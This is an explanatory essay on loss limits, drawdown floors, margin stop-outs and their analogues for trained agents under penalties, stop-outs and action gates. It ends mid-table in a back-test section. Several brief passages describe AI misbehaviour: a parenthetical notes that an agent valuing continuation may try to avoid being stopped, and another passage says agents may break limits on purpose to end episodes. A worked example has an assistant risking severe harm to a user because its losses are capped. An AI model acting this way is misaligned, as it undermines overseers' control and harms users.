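In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show that when people choose once in advance and again after receiving information, it is hard to rule out the information as the reason their choice changed. If people's preferences have a single peak, meaning that options get worse the further they are from a favourite, a study can reject time-consistency only if the later ranking of two options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Suppose traders prefer a 10% loss limit to a 20% limit at the start. If some prefer 20% after a fall and others still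 prefer 10%, differences in what they have learned could explain the change.

Heimer and colleagues point out that the median trade lasted only 3.6 hours, which leaves little time for news. But at 100 times leverage, even minor news can matter, and traders may believe that exchange rates tend to bounce back. Heimer and colleagues accept that the brokerage records can't provide a clean test, partly because traders may be unsure how prices behave.

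The objection is weaker against the experiments, because participants knew the odds and saw ten practice draws, and because each bet was independent of the last. Some may have wrongly believed that a win was due after a loss. But if they had believed this from the start, they should have planned to bet more after losses, and most plans were to bet less.

### An experiment in which most people kept to their plans

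A loss limit and a gain limit can't express every plan. For example, someone may want to stop after losing three bets even if they are ahead overall, and an experimenter who records only the two limits might mistake this for a change of mind. In *Eliciting Stopping Times*, Ebert and Voigt (2023) therefore let 400 people write complete plans for up to five bets of 25 pence at even odds.

Participants saw the possible running totals on a computer as a triangle of 15 balls, and marked whether they would stop or continue at each one. In some versions, a plan could also depend on the order of wins and losses, or leave a decision to chance. Participants then played ten rounds and could depart from the plan at any point.

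Half of the plans were loss-exit and a quarter were gain-exit. Among plans that resembled stop-loss orders, trailing limits, which rise as betting continues, were more than three times as common as fixed ones. This is a strong reason to be careful about experiments that offer only fixed limits.

The average participant followed their plan in 86.3% of decisions, and the median participant in 90.9%. In the basic version, people who departed from their plans tended to stop early when ahead and carry on when behind. After three straight losses in that version, participants departed from their plans only four times, each time carrying on when they had planned to stop.

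Heimer and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to contradict this. Participants set limits and then found out whether the limits were binding. Of those who reached a limit they could ignore, 80.7% kept betting.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Heimer and colleagues looked only at the moment when the plan called for stopping, while Ebert and Voigt counted every decision. Someone who continues three times as planned and then ignores the stop has followed the plan in 75% of decisions, but broke it the only time it called for stopping.

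The averages in Ebert and Voigt's study also suggest more loss chasing than the 86% figure implies. In the basic version, participants planned to make an average of 4.3 bets when they ended with a gain and 3.5 when they ended with a loss. When their plans could depend on the order of results, the averages were 3.8 and 3.2. In the actual rounds without randomisation, the averages were 4.0 and 3.9, a difference that was not statistically significant.

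Ebert and Voigt's design had features that could have made plans easier to keep. Participants could plan exactly what they wanted, and the screen showed the plan at every step with the planned action as the default. They also faced five bets, compared with 26 in the main experiment by Heimer and colleagues, so they had less chance to build up large losses. The people who ignored their limits in Heimer and colleagues' study had also made a plan, so making one is not enough to ensure that people keep it. Neither study varied these features separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

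### Orders that traders can cancel and orders they can't

Traders can use a stop-loss order to commit themselves to closing a losing trade, but most brokers let customers change the order. The trader has to act to keep the trade open, so the order may help someone who isn't paying attention. It does little to stop someone who is watching the price and wants to carry on.

Limits that people could ignore were as effective as binding ones at getting people to start betting. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". In the casino example, a gambler who trusts such a limit expects a score of 0.04 but ends up with −0.30. Without the limit, a gambler who expected to chase losses might not have started betting.

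Orders that traders can change are still sometimes useful. Ebert and Voigt cite a 2017 experiment by Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy in which giving participants the option to set loss and gain limits, which they could change, reduced the disposition effect.

Unlike a normal stop-loss order, the binding limits that attracted more people in the main experiment both forced participants to stop after a set loss and prevented them from leaving early after a gain. Both restrictions matter in the two-bet example. If the casino only forces the gambler to leave after a loss, the gambler still stops after a win, so the result is the same as betting once and scores −0.11. This is better than the −0.30 from chasing losses but worse than staying out. A stop-loss order that the trader can't cancel can therefore protect a naive trader without giving a sophisticated one any reason to trade. It also prevents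 the trader from responding to real news.

European rules require brokers and advisers to tell clients when a portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the quarter. Heimer and colleagues see this as a loss limit that can be ignored, and warn that it may encourage clients to take more risk from the start. They did not test the rule.

*Doing Less with More*, by Heimer and Imas, provides some evidence on a restriction that traders cannot remove, a regulatory cap on the leverage of retail currency traders. The cap limits borrowing and doesn't close losing trades, but Heimer and Imas argue that borrowing lets traders put off realising a loss. Traders under the cap became more willing to realise losses and performed better, and they found the same effects in an experimental market.

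## A fund that must cut its risk as its losses grow

Clients of professional fund managers often set a loss limit that the manager can't change. The limit usually applies to the drawdown, which is the percentage fall from the fund's highest value so far (its running peak). A fund that rises from 100 to 125 and falls back to 100 has a drawdown of 20%, although it has lost none of the original money. Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, note that a large drawdown can make clients withdraw their capital suddenly. Rodosthenous and Zhang (2020), in *When to sell an asset amid anxiety about drawdowns*, write that some client accounts also close after a small drawdown that lasts too long.

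Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, worked out how best to invest under such a limit. Their investor must never let wealth W fall below a fixed share α of the running peak M. Without the limit, this investor would keep the same share of wealth in the risky asset at every level of wealth. With it, the best policy is:

risky holding = k · (W − αM)

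Here αM is the floor, W − αM is the surplus above it, and k is a constant. Suppose the floor is 80% of the peak, k is 2, and the fund has fallen from a peak of 100:

| Wealth | Surplus above the floor | Risky holding | Holding of an investor who always keeps 40% at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 95 | 15 | 30 | 38 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 36 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 34 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

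A 10% loss of wealth halves the fund's risky holding, while the investor with a constant share sells only a little.

Cherny and Obłój extended the result to a much wider class of markets and limits. They proved that, over the long run, an investor with risk aversion ρ and a floor of α does exactly as well as an unrestricted investor with risk aversion α + ρ(1 − α). In a simple market where the risky asset returns μ more than cash on average and has volatility σ, this gives:

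k = μ / (σ² · (α + ρ(1 − α)))

With μ at 5.4%, σ at 15% and ρ at 2, k is 2, as in the table. Without the limit, the same investor would borrow to keep 120% of wealth in the risky asset, and would value access to the market as much as a safe return of 3.24% a year above cash. With the limit, that value falls to 1.08% a year, a loss of two-thirds by the investor's own standard.

A floor that rises with the fund's peak also limits how much risk the fund adds after a gain. If a fund at its peak of 100 gains 1, the floor rises by 0.8 and the risky holding by only 0.4, whereas with a fixed floor of 80 the holding would rise by 2. If the fund loses 1, the floor stays at 80 and the holding falls by 2. Grossman and Zhou therefore expect the risky holding to shrink when the fund is at an all-time high. They conjecture that if many investors behaved this way, they would create "resistance" as a market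 approached its previous record.

### The same wealth with a different past

A fund with 100 holds 40 in the risky asset if 100 is its peak, but only 8 if it once reached 120, because the floor is then 96. A single rule explains both holdings if the state includes the running peak, but someone who sees only the fund's current wealth might conclude that its attitude to risk has changed. Of the two traders with 80 in the earlier example, the one down from 100 would hold nothing in the risky asset, and the one up from 60 would hold 32.

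The policy is time-consistent when the state includes the peak. The floor, like Haviv's limit, applies to each path separately, so whether the rest of a plan is acceptable depends only on current wealth, the peak and what can still happen. This let Grossman and Zhou solve the problem with a Bellman equation.

A naive investor could apply the same limit but restart the calculation at every date, treating current wealth as the peak. The surplus is then always 20% of wealth, and the risky holding is always 40%. The last column of the table shows this investor. At each date the investor plans never to lose more than 20%, but wealth can still fall to 70 or 50.

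A penalty can produce similar behaviour without a hard floor. Rodosthenous and Zhang model an investor deciding when to sell an asset. The investor discounts the future at an ordinary rate, plus an "anxiety" rate while the price is more than a chosen distance below its peak. With an ordinary rate of 5% a year and an anxiety rate of 50%, each year spent that far below the peak cuts the value of a later sale by about 42%, compared with 5% in a normal year.

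An investor with mild anxiety does best to wait for a profit target, but severe anxiety can make it optimal to sell at a loss once the price falls far enough. If the investor also has little tolerance for drawdowns, the best policy can include a trailing stop, a selling price that rises with the peak. No outside rule makes this investor sell after losses, and the investor's choices stay consistent because time already spent in a drawdown reduces the value of every later sale by the same factor.

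### At the floor

At wealth 80, the fund in the table holds only cash. Cherny and Obłój point out that its wealth, measured against cash, stays constant from then on. In Grossman and Zhou's version, interest does not lift the fund above the floor because the floor rises at the same rate. The fund stays in cash even if the risky asset later doubles in price.

If the fund could trade continuously and prices never jumped, it would approach the floor without reaching it, because each loss would reduce the amount it had at risk. Real funds trade at intervals, so a large enough fall between trades can use up the whole surplus. The risky asset would have to fall by 50% if k were 2, but only by 20% if k were 5. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the policy can also lose its long-run growth advantage when the fund trades only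 at separate dates.

A fund close to the floor already has much the same problem. At wealth 82 it has 4 at risk, so a 10% rise in the market earns it 0.4.

If the owner wants the fund to be able to recover, the rule must allow it to take risk again. The owner could reset the peak to 80, which lowers the floor to 64 and lets the fund hold 32 in risky assets. But a second fall to the floor would leave the fund 36% below its original peak, and another reset would allow a total loss of almost 49%. Automatic resets therefore limit each round of losses but not the total. The owner could instead use a re-entry rule, under which someone tracks what the strategy would have earned and lets the fund take risk again after a good enough period. This doesn't limit the total loss either, because each re-entry allows further losses.

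If the contract states these conditions at the start, they are part of the problem and the manager can plan for them. If the contract doesn't allow a return to the market, the owner may regret that when the fund reaches its floor. The fund is then worth 80 whatever the market does, so an owner who still believes in the strategy has a good reason to change the contract.

### A position that stays open until half the margin is gone

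European retail clients who trade contracts for difference (CFDs) face a stop-out, with no gradual reduction beforehand. A CFD pays or charges the client for changes in the price of something the client doesn't own, such as a currency or a share index. The client puts up a small deposit, called the initial margin, and takes a much larger position.

In a May 2018 decision, the European Union's securities regulator (ESMA, 2018) required providers to close one or more of a client's CFDs when the account falls to "less than half of the total initial margin protection" for its open positions. The account's value for this purpose is its cash plus the net unrealised profit on those positions. The minimum initial margin is 3.33% of the position for major currency pairs, 5% for major share indices, 20% for individual shares and 50% for cryptocurrencies.

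Suppose a client deposits 1,000 euros and takes the largest permitted position in a major index, 20,000 euros. The provider must close the position once the account is worth less than 500 euros, which happens when the index falls by just over 2.5%. Until then, the client can keep the whole position. Its size rises from 20 times the money in the account to 39 times just before the close-out, whereas the fund with a floor reduces this ratio after every loss.

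The trigger also doesn't depend on the account's running peak. If the index first rises by 25%, the account grows to 6,000 and can then fall to 600, a drawdown of 90%, without a forced sale. After a forced sale, the client can immediately use the remaining 500 as margin for a new position of 10,000, since ESMA's decision contains no waiting period.

In guidance on the decision, ESMA (2018) explained that the rule covers the account as a whole, so profits on one CFD can keep a losing one open. It added that after a sudden jump in prices, the provider may have to close positions at a worse price than the one that triggered the rule. A separate rule, negative balance protection, prevents clients from losing more than the funds in the account.

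ESMA reported in *Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018), which renewed the measure, that national regulators had seen fewer automatic close-outs in August 2018, the first month of the rule, than in August 2017. This does not show that the rule changed how clients trade, because clients also had fewer accounts and traded less, market conditions were different, and the new margin requirements had reduced the positions they could take. National regulators later made the restrictions permanent. In *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (2026), ESMA reminded firms that products sold as "perpetual futures" are likely to fall under the same rules.

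### When selling after a loss raises returns

A drawdown floor and a margin stop-out both reduce risk after prices fall. Whether this also reduces the average return depends on what prices tend to do next. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, studied a rule that moves a whole portfolio into a safe asset when its total return over a recent window falls below a threshold. The rule moves the money back once the original strategy has one period with a high enough return.

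They call the change in expected return the stopping premium:

stopping premium = p · (safe return − expected return of the strategy while stopped out)

Here p is the share of time that the rule keeps the money out of the strategy. If returns follow a random walk, the strategy's expected return is the same after a loss as at any other time. If the strategy is expected to earn 5 percentage points a year more than the safe asset, and the rule keeps the money out 20% of the time, the rule lowers the expected return by 1 point a year. A different threshold changes how often the rule applies but can't make the premium positive.

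Stop-loss rules can help if returns have momentum, meaning that one bad period tends to lead to another. Here ρ is the correlation between one period's return and the next. When the rule stops the strategy, the latest return has typically been at least one standard deviation, σ, below average, and a fraction ρ of that shortfall carries over to the next period. Stopping therefore raises the expected return if, approximately, ρσ exceeds π, the strategy's usual advantage over the safe asset, or equivalently if ρ exceeds the Sharpe ratio, π/σ.

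The test is hard for a good strategy to pass. Kaminski and Lo calculate that an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is equivalent to a monthly ratio of 0.29, so the correlation between consecutive monthly returns would need to be at least 0.29. American stock futures had an annual ratio of 0.37 in their data, which lowers the required correlation to about 0.11. If losses tend to reverse, stopping is worse than under a random walk because the investor sells and misses the recovery.

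Many investors say they use stop-losses to protect themselves when the whole market turns bad. Kaminski and Lo model this with a market that switches at random between a good state and a bad one. They estimate average returns of +22.3% a year in the good state and −39.0% in the bad one. If cash earns 2%, a stop-loss rule raises the average return provided that the market is in the bad state for at least 33% of the time the investor is out of it. But if the investment earns more on average than cash even in the bad state, no stop-loss rule can raise the average return, however well it identifies that state.

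They also tested many versions of the rule on daily futures prices from January 1993 to November 2011, switching from American shares into 10-year government bonds. Rules that acted daily or weekly mostly lowered returns, but those that acted monthly or less often did better, and one of these raised returns by 1.5% and reduced volatility by 5%. These results leave out trading costs and depend on what the money moved into. Kaminski and Lo found that bonds tended to keep rising after long periods of losses in shares, and a fund that moved into cash would not get that benefit.

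Later evidence supports stop-losses more as a way to reduce risk than to raise returns. In a thesis on American shares, Dai (2021) found that stop-losses earned less on average than an optimised benchmark portfolio but reduced both overall risk and the risk of large losses, especially in falling markets. Alpha Architect (2016), an investment research site, reviewed a test of a 10% stop-loss on a strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers, using data from 1926 to 2013. It concluded that such rules can help with drawdowns, but that the extra trading adds costs and reduces performance.

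Research Affiliates, an asset manager, applies stop-losses to whole strategies as well as single positions. It cites a 2009 study by Lei and Li in which trailing stops reduced risk better than fixed ones. In a 2025 article, also carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), the firm warns that a stop-loss can trigger an exit just before a rebound and lock in the largest loss.

### What the owner gives up and why

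Suppose the risky asset falls by 10% three times and then recovers to its original price in three equal percentage steps. The fund with a floor at 80% adjusts its holding after each step. Its wealth falls from 100 to 90.2 and recovers only to 98.7, because it sold on the way down and bought back at higher prices. The investor who always keeps 40% at risk falls further, to 88.5, but ends with 100.8. The fund therefore ends 2.1 below this investor, though its low point was 1.8 higher.

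A stop-out can also end a sound strategy after bad luck. A fund that takes positions of constant size, with an expected gain of 6 points a year and a volatility of 10 points, will eventually reach a drawdown of 20 points even if its strategy never stops working. This takes 10.6 years on average. The trigger removes bad managers faster, since the average is 4 years for a fund with an expected gain of zero and about 2 years for one with an expected loss of 6 points a year.

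Total return is better evidence of the manager's skill than drawdown is. Suppose the owner is 70% confident that the fund gains 6 points a year on average and 30% confident that it loses 6. If the fund loses 20 points from the start, the owner should be only about 17% confident that it gains and should stop on the evidence alone. If it gains 20 points and then loses 20, the drawdown is the same, but the total return is zero and the owner should still be 70% confident. Continuing is then worth 2.4 points a year on average, which a stop-out would give up. The fall from the peak matters as evidence only if a strategy that once worked may have stopped working.

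Owners may still prefer a fixed limit, because they rarely know enough to make this calculation. An unskilled manager will probably blame the losses on bad luck, just as a skilled one will. A limit agreed in advance lets the owner act without deciding whether that explanation is true. It can also reduce the amount the fund has to sell in a crisis, because a fund that has already cut its positions has less left to sell. Mahmoud (2015), in *The Temporal Dimension of Risk*, notes that an abrupt fall can force a fund to liquidate under unfavourable conditions.

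The manager's pay can be a stronger reason for the rule. Suppose the manager receives 20% of any rise above the previous peak of 100 and bears none of the losses. At wealth 85, the manager could take a bet with a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 30. The bet costs the owner 6 on average before fees, but gives the manager a 40% chance of earning a fee of 3. Staying in cash earns the manager nothing. With the floor at 80 and k at 2, the fund can hold only 10 in the risky asset at wealth 85, so it can't place a bet that could lose 30. The same limit would also stop a skilled manager from taking a good bet of that size.

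## A trained agent under a penalty, a stop-out and a hard gate

A loss rule can change what an agent does before it has lost anything, because an agent that plans ahead considers the later consequences of a loss. The size of the change depends on whether the rule penalises the agent, stops it or blocks some of its actions.

### One bet under three rules

In each round, an agent chooses between a safe gain of 1 and a bet that wins 10 with a probability of 60% and loses 10 with a probability of 40%. The bet is worth 2 on average. The agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its expected total, and it knows the odds, so a loss teaches it nothing. With no rule, it bets in every round. The loss trigger is the first lost bet, and one of these rules then applies:

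- A penalty charges the agent c for every later bet.
- A stop-out ends the game, so the agent earns nothing more.
- A hard gate leaves only the safe action for the remaining rounds.

Before the rule is triggered, the agent chooses in the same way under all three rules. Betting earns 1 more on average than playing safe, but has a 40% chance of triggering the rule. If triggering it would reduce the agent's expected future earnings by L, the agent bets when 0.4 × L is less than 1, or equivalently when L is less than 2.5.

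Under the penalty, a bet after the first loss is worth 2 − c, so the agent keeps betting if c is below 1. Before the loss, it has an advantage of c in each round because its bets carry no penalty, and a 60% chance of keeping that advantage for another round. L is therefore c × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …), which stays below 2.5c. With c below 1, the agent bets in every round, before and after the loss.

Under the gate, an agent that has lost earns 1 a round, and one that hasn't can earn 2. L is now 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, which stays below 2.5 however many rounds remain. The agent bets every round until its first loss. Waiting would gain it nothing, because the gate allows betting until one bet fails, and postponing a bet doesn't add an extra bet. An agent facing a penalty above 1 makes the same choices as one under the gate.

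Under the stop-out, L is everything the agent could still earn, so the calculation starts from the last round:

- With one round left, the agent has no future earnings to lose. It bets, which is worth 2.
- With two left, L is 2. It bets, which is worth 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2.
- With three left, L is 3.2. It plays safe, which is worth 1 + 3.2 = 4.2, while betting would be worth 3.92.
- With four left, L is 4.2. It plays safe, which is worth 5.2, while betting would be worth 4.52.

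Each further round adds 1, so the agent plays safe until two rounds remain.

| Rounds left, no loss so far | No rule | Penalty of 0.5 | Hard gate | Stop-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (bet) | 2 (bet) | 2 (bet) | 2 (bet) |
| 2 | 4 (bet) | 3.8 (bet) | 3.6 (bet) | 3.2 (bet) |
| 3 | 6 (bet) | 5.5 (bet) | 5.0 (bet) | 4.2 (safe) |
| 4 | 8 (bet) | 7.1 (bet) | 6.2 (bet) | 5.2 (safe) |

None of the rules prevents the first loss. Over four rounds, an agent under the gate has an 87% chance of losing once and no chance of losing twice. The stop-out lowers the chance of a loss to 64%, but only because the agent waits to protect its future earnings.

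All three policies are time-consistent if the state records both the number of rounds left and whether the agent has lost a bet. The agent maximises the same expected total throughout, and the values in the table are calculated backward from the last round, so Bellman's principle holds. The stop-out agent that plays safe twice and then starts betting is following a plan it made before the first round; it has not learned anything or changed its preferences.

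This fails if the state leaves out the trigger. Under the gate, an agent with two rounds left must bet if it hasn't lost and play safe if it has, but a policy that depends only on the number of rounds left can't distinguish the two cases.

An agent's behaviour also depends on whether its planning or training took the rule into account. An agent trained with no rule bets in every round. If its owner later adds the gate, the agent acts exactly as it would have if it had trained with the gate, so the owner could add this gate to a finished system without retraining it. If the owner instead adds the stop-out, the agent's expected earnings are 4.35 over four rounds, compared with 5.2 for an agent that planned for the stop-out. Over 20 rounds the figures are about 5 and 21.2, so adding the stop-out without retraining would lose most of what the agent could earn.

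### Caution and gambling near ruin

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied the same choice without a final round. The agent's state is its distance from a boundary, and crossing it ends the process. A safe action moves the agent by a fixed amount, and a risky action moves it up or down at random. The reward in each round is the size of the move. The agent discounts later rewards exponentially and has no built-in aversion to risk.

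Chen solved 495 versions of this problem with different odds, payoffs and discount factors. In the versions with good prospects, both actions gain on average and the risky one gains more. In one of these, the safe action gains 1, and the risky action has a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy is to play safe at all 30 levels from which a single loss would reach the boundary, and to take the risk at every level above them. Near the boundary, the agent gives up an average of 4.1 a round because it would lose all its later gains if it were ruined.

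In the versions with bad prospects, every action loses on average, the safe one loses less, and the best policy reverses. In Chen's main example, the safe action loses 16, and the risky action has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 18. The agent gambles at the 16 levels nearest the boundary, where the safe action would ruin it immediately. The gamble can't prevent ruin for good, but it might postpone it, which helps because the agent discounts later costs. Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect and found it in all 69 versions with bad prospects.

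This result depends on the penalty for ruin, which is 100,000 in the main example and applies when the agent reaches the boundary. Without a penalty, the agent would prefer the safe action at those 16 levels, because it would lose 16 and then be finished, while a winning gamble would only expose it to more losses. With these payoffs, the penalty has to be several hundred before gambling becomes worthwhile.

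The pattern of caution when prospects are good and gambling when they are bad resembles the behaviour that prospect theory predicts in people. To compare the two, Chen defined a loss sensitivity for an agent at level S:

λ(S) = [V(S) − V(S − loss)] / [V(S + gain) − V(S)]

V is the agent's continuation value at a given level. A result above 1 means that moving down by one loss reduces this value by more than moving up by one gain would increase it. When prospects are good, λ settles far from the boundary at:

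λ = (z⁻ʳ − 1) / (1 − z), where β · [p·z + (1 − p)·z⁻ʳ] = 1 and z lies between 0 and 1

Here p is the chance of winning, r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain, and β is the discount factor. When gains and losses are equal, r is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/z. With a 65% chance of winning and β at 0.95, it gives 2.14, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 for people. The bet in the three-rule example has a 60% chance of winning, so the formula would give 1.80 with the same β.

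The formula matched the computed values with a median error of 0.14% across 343 versions with good prospects. Chen also divided λ's excess over 1 into a share from losses being larger than gains and a share from the boundary. The median share from larger losses was 4.6% when losses were 1.25 times as large as gains and 13.9% when they were twice as large.

Far from the boundary, Chen's agent takes the risky action every time, so a λ of 2 doesn't show reluctance to take good bets. The formula compares two changes in future value that both shrink towards zero as the agent moves away from the boundary. With the 60% bet, each extra 10 of distance cuts the value the agent still loses to the boundary by about 44%. How bad ruin is for the agent doesn't affect the final λ, so λ is weak evidence of how strongly the agent avoids ruin. The agent's choices near the boundary are better evidence.

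Chen also checked whether a program could learn this behaviour without knowing the odds. The program used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and trained for 500,000 episodes on each of the two main examples. Its estimated values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 when prospects were good and 1.00 when they were bad, and it learned the same cautious and gambling zones. Adding random noise to the moves, with a standard deviation of up to half the size of a loss, changed the final λ by less than 10% and left the zones in place.

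These are still simple problems, with one quantity to track, two actions and one boundary. The Q-learning program kept a separate estimate for every level, which is impossible in a system with many variables. Chen leaves large neural networks for later work and doesn't claim to explain human loss aversion.

### Agents that can't lose more than they have

Chen's agent pays for every loss in full, even if the loss takes it far past the boundary. Often the agent stops paying when its money runs out, and someone else covers the rest. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents in this position. Their agent has a budget b that rises and falls with its rewards, and it must stop when the budget reaches zero. The value of its best policy is:

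v(b, t) = max over a of { E[ max(R(a), −b) ] + E[ v(b′, t + 1) ] }, with v(0, t) = 0

R(a) is the reward for action a, and b′ is the next budget. The first term makes the agent more willing to take risks because no loss can count for more than b. The second makes it more cautious because an agent with no budget left earns nothing in later rounds. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that a large enough budget makes the agent risk-neutral. With a small budget, it tends to play safe when many rounds remain and gamble when few do.

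They give the example of an assistant program that tries to please a user with limited patience. The user's satisfaction is the budget, and the user leaves when it reaches zero. One exchange remains and the budget is 10:

| Reply | Effect on satisfaction | True average | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
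| Extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one is better on average for a user who bears the full loss. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would not correct this, because the assistant counts any loss above 10 as 10.

The designer can instead raise the reward for the neutral outcome from 1 to more than 9, so that the assistant asks for more detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the designer can reward outcomes but can't reward actions directly. They proved that such a designer can always rule out a bad outcome if some available action shares no outcomes with the actions that might cause it. Without such an action, success isn't guaranteed. For instance, rewarding the good outcome of the moderate answer would also make the extremely detailed answer more attractive,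 because both answers can lead to that outcome. A designer who can block the extremely detailed answer doesn't need to change the rewards.

Another of their examples is almost the same as the three-rule problem. A player with $1 chooses each round between a certain gain of $1 and a fair coin toss to win or lose $10, and must stop if the money runs out. If losses count in full, the toss gains nothing on average. With three rounds to play, the player should still start with the toss, because expected final wealth is then $6.88, compared with $6.50 after starting with the certain dollar. With ten rounds, the player should start with the certain dollar.

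Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on this game, all now well behind the best available. All five chose the certain dollar in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three models that reason at length before answering (OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the toss, and the other two chose the certain dollar. When told to answer quickly, the three reasoning models also chose the certain dollar.

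Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't present this as statistical evidence, and the published answers give extra reason for caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped counting losses at zero in the three-round game but counted the full $10 loss in the ten-round game. When losses count in full, the certain dollar is better however many rounds remain, so the two answers may differ more because the model read the rules differently than because the number of rounds changed.

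### Where to set a stop-out

An owner who wants an agent to use a good strategy from the beginning should set the stop-out more than one full-sized loss below the agent's starting point. If a single ordinary loss would trigger the stop-out, the agent won't use the strategy. With Chen's payoffs, an agent that starts 20 above the boundary plays safe for 11 rounds, earning 1 a round when it could earn 5.1. One that starts 31 above the boundary takes the risky action immediately.

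If the owner sets the stop-out too close to zero, an agent that is nearly out of money no longer bears the full cost of a bad bet and may gamble at the owner's expense. The owner can avoid this by stopping the agent while its remaining money still covers the largest loss it could make in one step. In the coin game, this means closing the account before it falls below $10.

Attaching a large penalty to the stop-out can backfire. When prospects are good, the penalty makes the agent more careful near the limit. When every option loses, the agent has a reason to gamble to put off the penalty. An owner who can't tell which situation the agent is in would do better to let it stop without a further charge. (An agent that values continuing may also look for ways to avoid being stopped, which is a separate problem.)

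In Chen's main examples, the cautious zone is as wide as one risky loss and the gambling zone is as wide as one safe step. An owner can narrow both by making the agent take smaller steps as it approaches the limit. The fund with a drawdown floor did this by cutting its risky holding as its surplus shrank. A rule that allows full-sized bets up to the limit, like the margin stop-out for retail traders, leaves both zones at full width.

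The stop-out agent in the three-rule example became bolder in its last two rounds because it had little future income left to protect. This did no harm there because the bets were favourable and the agent bore its own losses. If the agent could pass large losses to someone else, its owner would need a tighter gate near the end of the period.

### Building the rules into training

Designers can train an agent under a penalty by subtracting the penalty from its reward. The three-rule example had a single threshold, but real problems have many states, and the gain from breaking a rule varies between them. A single penalty may therefore be large enough in some states and too small in others, and the trained agent then breaks the rule wherever the gain exceeds the penalty. Designers rarely know in advance how large the penalty needs to be.

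A stop-out can enter training as a random end to an episode, with a probability that depends on the size of the violation. This method is called constraints as terminations. If δ is the chance of ending, the value of a step becomes:

V(s) = r + γ · (1 − δ) · V(s′)

The usual form sets δ in proportion to the size of the current violation relative to the largest recent one, up to a chosen maximum. A small violation then takes away a small share of the agent's future rewards, and a large one may take away most of them. In the three-rule example, suppose every loss has a 50% chance of ending the game. The agent now bets whenever its future earnings are below 5 instead of 2.5, so it bets in the last four rounds instead of the last two. This deters violations only if the agent expects to gain by continuing. If its remaining rewards are negative on average, the agent will learn to violate the limits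 to end the episode.

Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to train a simulated spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. The spacecraft approaches the object, presses on opposite sides of it with the flat discs at the ends of its two arms, and stops it rotating. Limits apply throughout to contact force, motor effort, the push on the spacecraft's body and collisions.

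In this task, the method could respond too weakly to violations during the grasp, because each limit has one scale, which follows the largest violation at any stage. If violations of 100 occur during the approach, a violation of 5 during the grasp gets only a twentieth of the maximum chance of ending the episode, even if 5 is enough to spoil the grasp. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore split each such limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one, with its own scale, that applies only once the spacecraft is in contact with the object.

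They also added a gate that scales down any command to move the arms while the object is far away. Without it, the program could learn to grab the object and pull it in instead of flying the spacecraft closer. The gate makes this impossible, whereas a penalty would only discourage it. But the grasp became unreliable only when they removed both this gate and a similar one on the rewards, so either gate alone was enough. The finished program succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 randomised simulated trials.

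A gate can also work as an action filter, which checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it breaks a rule. Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put one around a stock-trading program. Let B be the room left before the drawdown limit, meaning the limit minus the current drawdown. The filter allows a trade only if:

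predicted B tomorrow ≥ 0.9 × B today

With a limit of 20% and a drawdown of 10%, the predicted drawdown for the next day may not exceed 11%. The prediction assumes that each stock earns its average return over the last 20 days minus one standard deviation. If a trade fails the test, the filter replaces it with the closest trade that passes. Orra and colleagues applied the filter both during and after training, and added a small penalty for proposing trades that fail.

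Like the drawdown floor, this filter makes the agent reduce its risk as the drawdown nears the limit. But a day's return can be more than one standard deviation below average, so the actual drawdown can pass the limit. B is then negative, and the condition requires a predicted recovery. Moving everything into cash doesn't meet it because cash can't recover the loss.

### What happened in back-tests

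*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the clearest figures on penalties and filters. The researchers trained programs to divide money among ten funds holding American shares, bonds, gold and silver. A statistical model classified each day's market as bull, bear or crisis, and six rules set different limits for each class. Shares had to make up at least 40% of the portfolio in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio could always comply. Like rules triggered by losses, these limits change what the program may do when conditions worsen, but they depend on the state of the market rather than the program's own losses.

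One program lost reward whenever it broke a rule, and had to discover by trial and error which changes avoided the penalty. Another had a safety term in its training objective. At each step, the training procedure drew eight portfolios that this program might choose, scored how well each satisfied the rules, and adjusted the program to raise the average score. The procedure calculated the direction of that adjustment directly from the mathematical form of the rules.

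Yıldız and colleagues trained their programs on prices from 2005 to 2020 and tested them on those from January 2021 to May 2026. They trained each program five times, and nothing corrected the programs' choices during the test.

| Portfolio | Days breaking a rule | Crisis days breaking a rule | Total return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for return only, told the market class | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92% | 29% |
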